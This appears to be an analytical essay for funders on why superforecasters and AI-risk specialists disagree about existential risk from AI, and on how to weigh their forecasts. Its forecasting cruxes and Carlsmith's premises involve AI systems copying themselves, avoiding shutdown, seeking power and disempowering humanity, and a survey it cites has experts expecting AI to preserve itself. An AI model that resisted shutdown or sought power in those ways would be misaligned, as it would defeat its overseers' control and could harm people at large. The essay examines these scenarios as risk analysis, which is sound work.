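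Critics of the tournament had complained that its participants barely engaged with each other and that few could make a good case for AI risk. This time the sceptics began by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. They also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

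After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, though their mean had fallen from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one changed nothing. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

Even the fall in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six said that politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4 that March, and one of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. Only two gave reasons that might have come from the discussions. One had put more weight on an AI takeover that leaves people alive, and the other had learned that early humans were less deadly to other human species than they had expected.

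Some sceptics changed their estimates for reasons that had little to do with AI. One doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher. Another, who had started at 0.000001%, thought there was about an even chance of changing that number within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and so raised it immediately. This was sound reasoning, because forecasters should expect their future revisions to average zero.

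The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains part of the gap on extinction, but most people in the two groups would still disagree even if it didn't matter.

### Two scores for a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. The organisers turned the best of them into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for hour-long ones. Participants estimated the chance that each event would happen, P(C), and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did, P(U|C). The organisers used these answers and each person's present estimate of the risk, P(U), to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen, P(U|¬C).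 They could do this because P(U) has to equal the average of P(U|C) and P(U|¬C), weighted by the chances that the event does and doesn't happen.

The value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × K(P(U|¬C), P(U))

K is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

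It is zero when p and q are equal, and the study's figures use logarithms to base 10.

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The score is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so this crux gives Alice about 2% of the most she could learn. A crux with a percentage that small can evidently still change someone's estimate by enough to matter to a funder.

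The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much closer an answer would bring two people. Their disagreement, D, is K(a, b) + K(b, a), where a and b are their estimates of the risk. This simplifies to the difference between the estimates multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. The score is then

VOD = D now − [g × D if C happens + (1 − g) × D if it doesn't],

where g is a compromise between the two people's forecasts for the crux (the geometric mean of their odds). A positive score means that they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer.

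Suppose Bob puts the risk at 1% and Carol puts it at 60%, and they disagree almost entirely about whether AGI will arrive. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving but would put the risk at 60% if it did. Carol gives it a 99% chance and would put the risk at 60% either way. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would be zero if AGI arrived and 1.53 if it didn't. With g at 50%, the VOD is 1.28 − 0.5 × 1.53, or about 0.52, which is 40% of their current disagreement.

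### What closing 5% of the gap means

No question was expected to remove anywhere near 40% of the disagreement between the typical pair in the study. One of the best was whether METR, which measures AI capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. The middle-ranked pair on this question were a sceptic, Blake, at 0.20%, and a concerned participant, Yael, at 22.9% (both names are aliases). The answer was expected to remove 5.35% of their disagreement.

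If METR does reach that conclusion, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so the gap between them will widen from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If it doesn't, Yael will drop to 19.4% and Blake will stay at about 0.2%, which leaves a gap of about 19. With the compromise probability of 22% for the crux, the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than now. (Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 1.2 points, but they apply 5.35% to the gap in percentage points, whereas it is a share of the logarithmic score D.)

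The gap is expected to narrow because Yael becomes less worried in the more likely case, where years pass without such a finding, and not because the two move toward each other. The amount of narrowing also depends on whose forecast for the crux is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can consistently expect their own estimate to fall. With Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9.

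Low estimates also limit the scores. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because that would imply a present estimate higher than 0.1%. The expected size of any change in the sceptics' estimates therefore had to be small.

The table gives both groups' medians for six of the cruxes. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always average out as one person's estimates would.

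| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: sceptics / concerned | Risk estimate if it does: sceptics / concerned | Risk estimate if it doesn't: sceptics / concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 0.10% / 22.8% |
| Median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 0.02% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 6% | 0.10% / 32.4% |
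| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 40% | 0.12% / 18.9% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% | 0.10% / 23.8% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% |

Among the cruxes that resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. The typical sceptic would learn nothing from whether alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, had halved their estimates of the risk. Learning the answer would be expected to widen the typical pair's disagreement by 10%, mostly because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, which would leave the concerned group more worried than before.

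People can also interpret the same event differently. One sceptic objected that METR might find the three abilities in a very weak form, and that the finding would prompt developers to improve their safeguards. Some concerned participants said the finding would slightly reassure them, because it would show that someone was testing AI well enough to catch the problem.

### The cruxes by late 2026

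Most of the deadlines fall in 2030, so nobody can score the whole set yet. But the mathematics event in the table seems to have happened already. That question covered the Millennium Prize Problems, the remaining problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the Collatz conjecture. Todd reports that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. This appears to qualify, although a panel of researchers at the funder decides the official answer.

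The sceptics had thought this result twice as likely as the concerned group had, so if anything it supports the sceptics' view of AI progress. But it gives neither group much reason to change its estimate of the risk. In 2023 the median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after such a result, and the median concerned participant expected to put it at 20%. Those were also the two groups' median estimates at the end of the study.

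AI has had no large effect on GDP so far. Its effect on economic growth is another subject of constant argument, but the typical participant would have learned nothing about the risk from the answer to the growth question, whatever it was. Two of the facts about AI that a newspaper reader might think most relevant to this dispute are therefore nearly irrelevant to the participants.

The sceptics' own best crux, which is about superforecasters' estimate of the risk, is still unresolved. Superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than they used to, but that doesn't establish how high they think the risk is. The organisers planned to ask the tournament's superforecasters for their estimate in 2030, and a funder who wants an earlier answer could pay for someone to ask them now.

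### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement and found moderate evidence against the first, that the two sides hadn't understood each other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study pointed out that the sceptics' summary omitted the argument at the top of the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This argument is close to the centre of the dispute, so the sceptics may have understood the separate arguments better than the view that connected them.

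The results for the cruxes count against a second explanation, that the groups mainly expect different things to happen before 2030. They disagreed about many of the events, sometimes enormously, but learning how any single one turned out would usually leave most of the gap between their risk estimates. Nobody asked how the estimates would change if several surprising things happened together, so a combination of events could narrow the gap more.

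Different expectations for the longer term explain much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the concerned group giving a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy some systems.

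The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in typical human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The headline finding of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

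| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

The arguments didn't produce this agreement, which came to light because a participant suggested a survey. The groups also fear different things. The concerned group's median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, against about 0.02% for the sceptics, who gave more weight to surveillance states and other misuse that would leave people alive but miserable. For a funder, the most useful number in the table is probably the sceptics' 7.6%. It is more than 60 times their estimate for existential catastrophe, and it covers this century, whereas a forecast for the year 3023 can hardly guide a grant.

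The remaining explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and thought many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether extinction or survival was the extraordinary claim.

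Rosenberg and colleagues say that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, which is that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while someone predicting continuity can cite the historical record. That seems right, though it doesn't make the long arguments more reliable.

### How much 22 people can show

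With only eleven people on each side, recruiting one or two different people could have changed the medians and the ranking of the cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues tested how much by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the original groups, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The sceptics' top crux ranked above each of the others in only about three-quarters of these samples, and the order of the lower-ranked cruxes was mostly due to chance.

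The organisers recruited people who disagreed, which left out everyone with views in between. They also looked for good communicators who would collaborate. If even these people hardly changed each other's views, an ordinary debate would probably change them even less.

Recruitment for the concerned group began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff. The foundation was a major funder of work on AI risk, so its staff knew whom to ask, but they may also have favoured people who reasoned as they did. Several members of the concerned group had good forecasting records, so the study didn't cleanly compare forecasting skill with knowledge of AI. Only the sceptics had a reading list and seminars, which made the study a much more thorough test of whether the case for AI risk would persuade sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case would persuade the concerned group.

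### Where superforecasters left Carlsmith's argument

Another exercise from the same period shows more precisely where the two sides disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had broken the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI into six premises, estimated a probability for each, and multiplied them. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares their estimates from May 2023 with his own. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last two columns show the running products.

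| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, running product | Superforecasters, running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is feasible to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
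| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises of Carlsmith's argument were, together, twice as likely as he did. These premises are that people will be able to build dangerous AI, will have a motive to build it, and will find safe AI much harder to make. The superforecasters' overall risk estimate was still lower than his because they gave lower probabilities to the second half of the argument. The largest difference was over whether very costly failures would lead to humans losing control, which they thought was an eighth as likely as he did. Showing these forecasters that alignment is hard would do little to raise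 their overall estimate, because most of them already thought so. Evidence about whether governments and companies could contain a failure would matter far more.

The superforecasters gave the argument as a whole a probability of 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the separate premises. Multiplying a group's medians doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' overall estimates. There is also a known worry that people who estimate each premise in turn don't properly assume that all the earlier ones are true, which would make the product too low.

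The superforecasters gave a still higher estimate when the question was framed differently. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, and the chance of AGI arriving by then at 40%. The product is 2.4%, before adding any risk from AGI that arrives later. Superforecasters in the tournament's follow-up survey had said 3% on the same assumption about AGI. The events being forecast weren't identical, but a funder should be slow to treat any one figure as what superforecasters believe.

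Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' bare numbers on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He thought the last premise was largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority. He had also expected many thoughtful people to give lower figures, so his estimate already accounted for some of the disagreement.

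That last reason is sound if Carlsmith applied it consistently. Suppose he had thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters' estimate would be lower than his, and that a higher one would have raised his own from 5% to 9%. A lower one would then have to reduce his to 4%, because 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5. Even an expected disagreement therefore justifies a small change, and Carlsmith accepts this.

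His first reason is weaker, as he half concedes. Good forecasters may be better mainly at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, and that kind of skill needn't show up in their written arguments. He was also judging criticism of his own work while employed by the foundation that funded both the review and a great deal of work on AI risk. None of this makes him wrong, but a funder has reason to want the same judgement from someone with less at stake. (When to defer to a group whose arguments fail to persuade is the subject of the next section.)

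### What a survey of AI experts adds

AI experts divide in a similar way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey of 111 of them, found that some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while another cluster expected advanced systems to act as agents and try to preserve themselves. Yet 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think the risk is real but smaller than insiders say.

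Severin Field, who ran the survey, suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from real disagreement. Only 21% of respondents were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

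But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly with rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks (0.23 in absolute value, or about 5% of the variation in answers). Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the effects of the texts were too similar to tell apart. Only 87 people reached this stage and the texts took under five minutes to read, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

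The 2023 collaboration is a better test of Field's suggestion, at least for superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, learned the arguments well enough to repeat them, and remained sceptical. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain their scepticism, though it may explain why some machine-learning researchers dismiss the risk.

### Different starting points, or motivated belief?

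If misunderstanding isn't the main cause of the disagreement, two explanations remain, with quite different consequences for a funder. The groups may have reasoned properly from different assumptions, or one or both may believe what suits them.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's proof that rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start with identical probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. The participants had seen each other's estimates and still disagreed, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. The article calls the assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic.

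Even strong shared evidence closes a gap slowly when people start from different estimates. If a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned person at 20% both see evidence that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, the sceptic moves to 1.2% and the concerned person to 71%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence with a ratio of about 200 rather than ten, and the eight weeks of discussion included no evidence nearly that strong.

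One argument for motivated belief is that the two groups have different amounts to lose by changing their minds. A commenter on the study argued that AI safety insiders, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster could raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% and lose little personally. Rosenberg and colleagues also do not rule out motives other than the search for truth. Each group would learn most from its own side changing its mind, which looks suspicious too, although people with good reasons to trust their colleagues' judgement would answer the same way.

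The direction of the changes is some evidence against this reading. Three members of the concerned group treated the sudden political attention of 2023 as a reason to worry less. If they had been protecting their importance, they could have treated it as proof that they had been right.

Stubbornness isn't a reliable sign of motivated reasoning. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated, so failure to converge is common well outside the debate about AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which conversations with an AI that offered personally tailored evidence durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had attributed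 to motivated reasoning. Those conversations could draw on facts about past events, but no such facts are available about 2100.

On balance, different starting assumptions are the better explanation for the disagreement, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect. A funder who accepts this explanation shouldn't expect another round of debate to produce an agreed estimate of the risk, or take the lack of one as a sign of bad faith.

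The 2023 study offers a way to test this, because its participants wrote down in advance how they would respond to each crux. If METR or a similar group hasn't found the three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate of the risk should be about 19%. If it has, the typical sceptic's estimate should have risen from 0.1% to about 1%. People who reason honestly from different assumptions should make roughly the changes they predicted, unless other news has intervened. People defending a belief will tend to find reasons why the result doesn't count. Only large departures from the predictions would be informative, though, because the predictions are shaky. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk after two escalating AI disasters was 37% when its members spent ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent an hour.

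## When a funder should defer, and to whom

Structured argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups, so a funder can't wait for one side to persuade the other. The funder can still defer, which means moving towards a group's estimate just because the group holds it. Most people do this when they take an umbrella because a forecaster expects rain, without hearing the reasons. Deferring is harder when forecasters disagree, and harder still when the listener has already formed a different view.

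Suppose a programme officer at a foundation has read the main arguments and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 10%. The officer then learns that the median forecasts in the 2022 tournament were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Philosophers have proposed several rules for revising an estimate in response to such disagreement, and they would give this officer estimates ranging from 0.38% to 10%.

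### Four rules for responding to disagreement

Full deference means adopting the advisor's probability as one's own:

P(H | the advisor gives H probability x) = x.

Roussos (2020) defends the rule of deferring to an expert by appealing to calibration in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*. If events a forecaster calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time, listeners can treat the forecasts as known odds, and even an imperfect expert will usually beat a layperson's guess. But human extinction can happen only once, so it has no such frequency. The rule also needs a single advisor, because a funder can't believe the risk is both 0.38% and 3%. Roussos concludes that models of this kind can't resolve a disagreement between experts.

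The officer can't settle the matter by choosing the group with the better scores. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 scored questions, but the experts did better on AI, so the answer would depend on which questions count. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) raises a more basic objection, which is that nobody sensible defers to an advisor no matter what she says. Listeners would conclude that even a trusted forecaster had gone mad if she predicted a rain of eggplants.

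The equal weight view is for disagreements between epistemic peers. In Elga's usage, the officer counts someone as a peer if, should the two disagree, the officer thinks each equally likely to be mistaken. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of disagreement*, gives the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. If one friend works out a share of $43 and another, equally good at arithmetic, gets $45, each should find the two answers about equally credible. Suppose the officer treats the superforecasters' median as the opinion of one peer. A plain average then gives 5.2%, or 4.5% if the AI experts' median counts as another peer. (A plain average is only the simplest reading. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that several obvious ways of making "equal weight" precise don't work.)

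Elga's main argument for the view concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one friend is 70% confident of being right whenever the two disagree. After a hundred disagreements, that friend will believe they were right in about seventy of them and conclude that they are the better judge. That conclusion is absurd, because their only evidence for it is their own opinions.

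The usual objection is that people who followed the rule would have no convictions left, since thoughtful people disagree about almost everything. Elga replies that in real disputes, people disagree about many related questions at once. For example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion, and the rule doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's view. Likewise, an insider who thinks superforecasters are wrong about the pace of AI, the difficulty of alignment and the value of long theoretical arguments won't count them as peers on extinction, and the superforecasters can reject the insider as a peer for the same reason.

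Elga's reply lets each side keep its convictions by ignoring the other, which doesn't help a funder who has to choose between them. Unlike Ann, the funder has answers to some of the related questions. Scored forecasts of AI progress give a reason, independent of the funder's own view of the danger, to trust or distrust each group.

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that even someone who has judged the evidence correctly should give a dissenting peer some weight. This suggests that the officer should not simply stay at 10%, even after considering every argument that the superforecasters can offer. Kelly's example is a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently calls it unsound. If she may ignore the first colleague, she will be just as confident when she meets the second and may ignore that one too,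 and so on through the whole profession. It would be unreasonable of her to remain certain after that, even though the proof is valid.

Under Kelly's total evidence view, a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it. He objects that giving opinions equal weight ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Under the equal weight rule, their average of 0.8 counts as reasonable, even though neither had good grounds for their original estimate. Two specialists who had both overrated a weak argument could reassure each other in this way, as could two superforecasters who had both dismissed a strong one.

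On Kelly's view, the officer should lower their 10% estimate, by less if the arguments do support something like 10% and by more if they don't. Carlsmith's small reduction after the superforecasters reviewed his premises fits this pattern. Kelly accepts that people can only imperfectly tell from the inside how well they have judged the arguments, but he thinks they can tell to some extent. His view seems right as a description of good reasoning, but it doesn't give a foundation's board a figure that anyone else could check.

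### More information or better judgement

An advisor may deserve deference for knowing more, or for reasoning better from what everybody knows. The philosopher Ned Hall calls someone with more information a database expert and someone with better judgement an analyst expert. Elga separates information from judgement in the same way, and gives a rule for an advisor whose judgement is good but who lacks some information X that the listener has:

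P(H | the advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X).

The listener should believe what the advisor would believe after learning any relevant facts that only the listener knows. Elga imagines a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that her listener has been seeding the clouds. The listener should use the chance she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her.

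Superforecasters are closer to analysts, because they earned that name by weighing public information on many subjects. Insiders are closer to databases, because they know the systems, the arguments and often the developers' plans. The evidence the officer needs to take into account therefore includes the case for AI risk and everything that has happened in AI since October 2022. The superforecasters behind the 0.38% forecast lacked much of this evidence, so even an officer who fully trusts their judgement shouldn't adopt the figure as it stands. The superforecasters who studied the case for AI risk in 2023 still gave low estimates, but they couldn't know what AI would achieve by 2026.

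If the specialists' only advantage were more information, sharing it with the forecasters should have closed most of the gap between their estimates, but it didn't. Either some of the specialists' knowledge takes years to acquire, or they also claim better judgement about AI. A funder who defers to them because of their judgement needs some evidence of it besides their risk estimates.

### A novice facing two experts

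In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals by third parties, signs of vested interests or bias, and track records.

A novice can't check most of the claims in an expert's argument, but can notice when one side answers the other's points but gets no answer to its own. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, and warns that a polished debater can fake it. Neither side plainly won on this test in the 2023 collaboration, though the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's leading argument, which counts slightly against the sceptics.

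Goldman observes that credentials usually rest on agreement, because established authorities certify people who share their methods and basic beliefs. This is fairly true of jobs at AI safety organisations. Superforecasters earned their title from the scores on their forecasts, not from anyone's approval, but those forecasts were mainly about geopolitics. AI risk specialists' careers depend on the risk being serious, and the career of the grant officer consulting them may too.

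Track records support the AI experts on the pace of AI, but they don't support any group on whether AI will kill people. A funder therefore has reason to defer to AI experts on when powerful systems will arrive without also adopting their view of the danger.

### The case for ignoring superforecasters on AI

An AI safety insider argued in 2026 that superforecasters' views on AI risk should lead to almost no change in anyone else's. The argument allows four grounds for deferring to people and finds that superforecasters meet none of them:

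- **A good record in exactly the relevant field.** Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, and skill at geopolitics doesn't seem to carry over.
- **Strong selection for true beliefs.** Mathematicians pass this test because other people can check their proofs. Selection among forecasters is much weaker.
- **A habit of giving correct arguments that change the listener's mind.** The superforecasters this insider had met were reasonable people who knew little about AI, and leaned on the rarity of extinction from new technology.
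- **Much greater intelligence, together with honesty.** Becoming a superforecaster takes some ability, but so does a perfect score on a college entrance exam, and nobody defers to people for that.

Others in the discussion agreed. A former employee of a forecasting platform recalled that many professional forecasters had hardly heard the arguments for AI risk and showed no interest in them. Another participant pointed out that a grantmaker deciding whether to fund an organisation is also making a forecast, and that few people would expect superforecasters to do better than the grantmaker. On this view, forecasting questions range from geopolitics to chess, where a specialist obviously wins, and nobody knows where long-term AI risk falls in that range.

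One reply was that the first ground sets a standard nobody meets. Forecasting a catastrophe requires predicting technical progress, regulation, the spread of the technology and the response of governments, and no one has a proven record across all of these. The second ground has the same problem. Bach's *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status ...* discusses research showing that experts do better than novices in fields that give direct feedback, such as chess and meteorology, but generally don't in long-term political forecasting. AI safety insiders get no direct feedback about extinction either. Applied evenly, the four grounds give a funder little reason to defer to insiders on the danger.

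The other main reply was that the argument risks being circular. Someone who uses their own theory of AI to judge superforecasters' arguments bad, and then dismisses the superforecasters' conclusions for that reason, has assumed part of what is in dispute. The insider answered that people have to judge arguments with whatever understanding they have, and that the real question is whether AI resembles earlier technologies or the arrival of a more intelligent species. The insider is right that judging arguments this way is unavoidable, but the resulting judgment isn't independent evidence that the other side reasons badly.

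Under Bayes' rule, the superforecasters' low estimate is uninformative only if they were equally likely to give it whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Suppose the officer puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, and thinks the superforecasters had a 90% chance of giving a low estimate if AI won't cause extinction and an 85% chance if it will. The officer's estimate would then fall only to 9.5%. If the second figure is 60%, the estimate would fall to 6.9%. The evidence that superforecasters were slow to notice AI progress supports a figure nearer 85%, because people who overlook a technology will call it safe whether or not it is. The officer therefore has good reason to make a small update, but not to skip updating altogether.

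### Epistemic modesty

Lewis (2017) defends the opposite position most fully, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than a peer's, and less than that of someone better placed to judge. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, his equal in every relevant way, is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too, since neither has any special reason to favour their own opinion. Averaging also cancels errors. In the simplest case, the average of a hundred independent guesses has a tenth of the typical error of one guess.

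Lewis asks people who want to overrule the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that a group made mistakes isn't enough, because the critic may have made the same ones or worse. An officer who dismisses superforecasters over their AI forecasts, but whose own forecasts have never been scored, will find the question hard to answer. If the superforecasters really are unreliable here, the next step is to look for a better-placed group, which needn't be the officer or the AI safety community. It could be the wider panel of AI experts, whose conditional forecasts from 2026 imply roughly a 4% to 8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

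Modesty doesn't determine which group a funder should defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Choosing the physicists required enough knowledge of the subject to recognise that the question was about physics. In Lewis and Habryka's *Trusting experts*, Lewis roughly equates expertise with knowledge of the subject matter, which would favour AI specialists over generalists. But he also discounts groups that people join because of what they already believe. Most philosophers of religion are theists, for instance, and he gives their agreement less weight for that reason. The same discount should apply to AI safety insiders.

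The philosopher Brian Weatherson notes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject anything as strong as Lewis's rule, so someone who follows the rule consistently should apparently give it up. Lewis doesn't apply the rule to itself, and admits that this exception is inelegant. The objection matters less to a funder than to a philosopher, because a rule can improve decisions even if it doesn't hold for every belief, including belief in the rule itself.

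### Counting opinions that depend on each other

The case for modesty rests largely on how many people hold a view, but that number is weak evidence when people have copied each other. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand of them add no support to his opinion. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that most of their Harvard-trained contemporaries rejected. Students who adopt a good teacher's view may well be right more often than if they had worked alone, but their agreement isn't additional evidence for that view.

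A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of scale. If n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the 59 AI safety leaders who answered the 2026 survey would count as about two. With 0.2, they would count as about five. Nobody has measured the correlation, but many of these people read the same authors, attend the same meetings and depend on the same few funders. A foundation that finds its grantees in agreement may partly be hearing its own opinion repeated.

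The 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI would also count as about five under this formula, at a correlation of 0.2. They talk to each other, and Kelly adds that two people who would respond to evidence in the same way count as one even if they have never met. A shared habit of expecting little change would have that effect. A funder therefore shouldn't decide by the size of either group, and should give extra weight to people whose conclusions are unusual for their circle, such as a worried superforecaster or an alignment researcher with a low estimate.

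### From 3.38% to 17.42%

One forum writer has published every step of an attempt to apply these ideas. In 2025 the writer started from a list of eleven claims that contradict the case for AI doom, drawn up by Liron Shapira of the AI Doom Debates newsletter. The writer put a probability on each claim and arrived at a 37.5% chance of doom. This seemed too high, so the writer cut it to 3.38% on account of past false prophecies of doom, superforecasters' low estimates, and the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. A year later the writer judged most of this discount a mistake. By then the eleven probabilities gave 42.22%, and the writer combined this with a superforecaster figure of 0.88%, giving the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

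0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Nearly all of the fourteen-percentage-point increase came from the change of method. The new weights would have turned the original 37.5% into 15.5%, so new views about AI added only about two points. Some of the revision was clearly justified, because developers and officials had started to warn publicly about the risk and their silence was no longer evidence against it.

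The 60% weight on the superforecasters is harder to defend, and the writer calls it largely arbitrary. It counts them together as one and a half people like the writer. Under Lewis's rule, with 60 superforecasters as peers who all gave the median answer, the combined estimate would be about 1.6%. If their errors overlap so much that they count as only five peers, it would be 7.8%. The writer reduced their weight partly because they had given Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance, but the post includes no scored forecasts by the writer to compare with that miss, so it doesn't answer Lewis's question.

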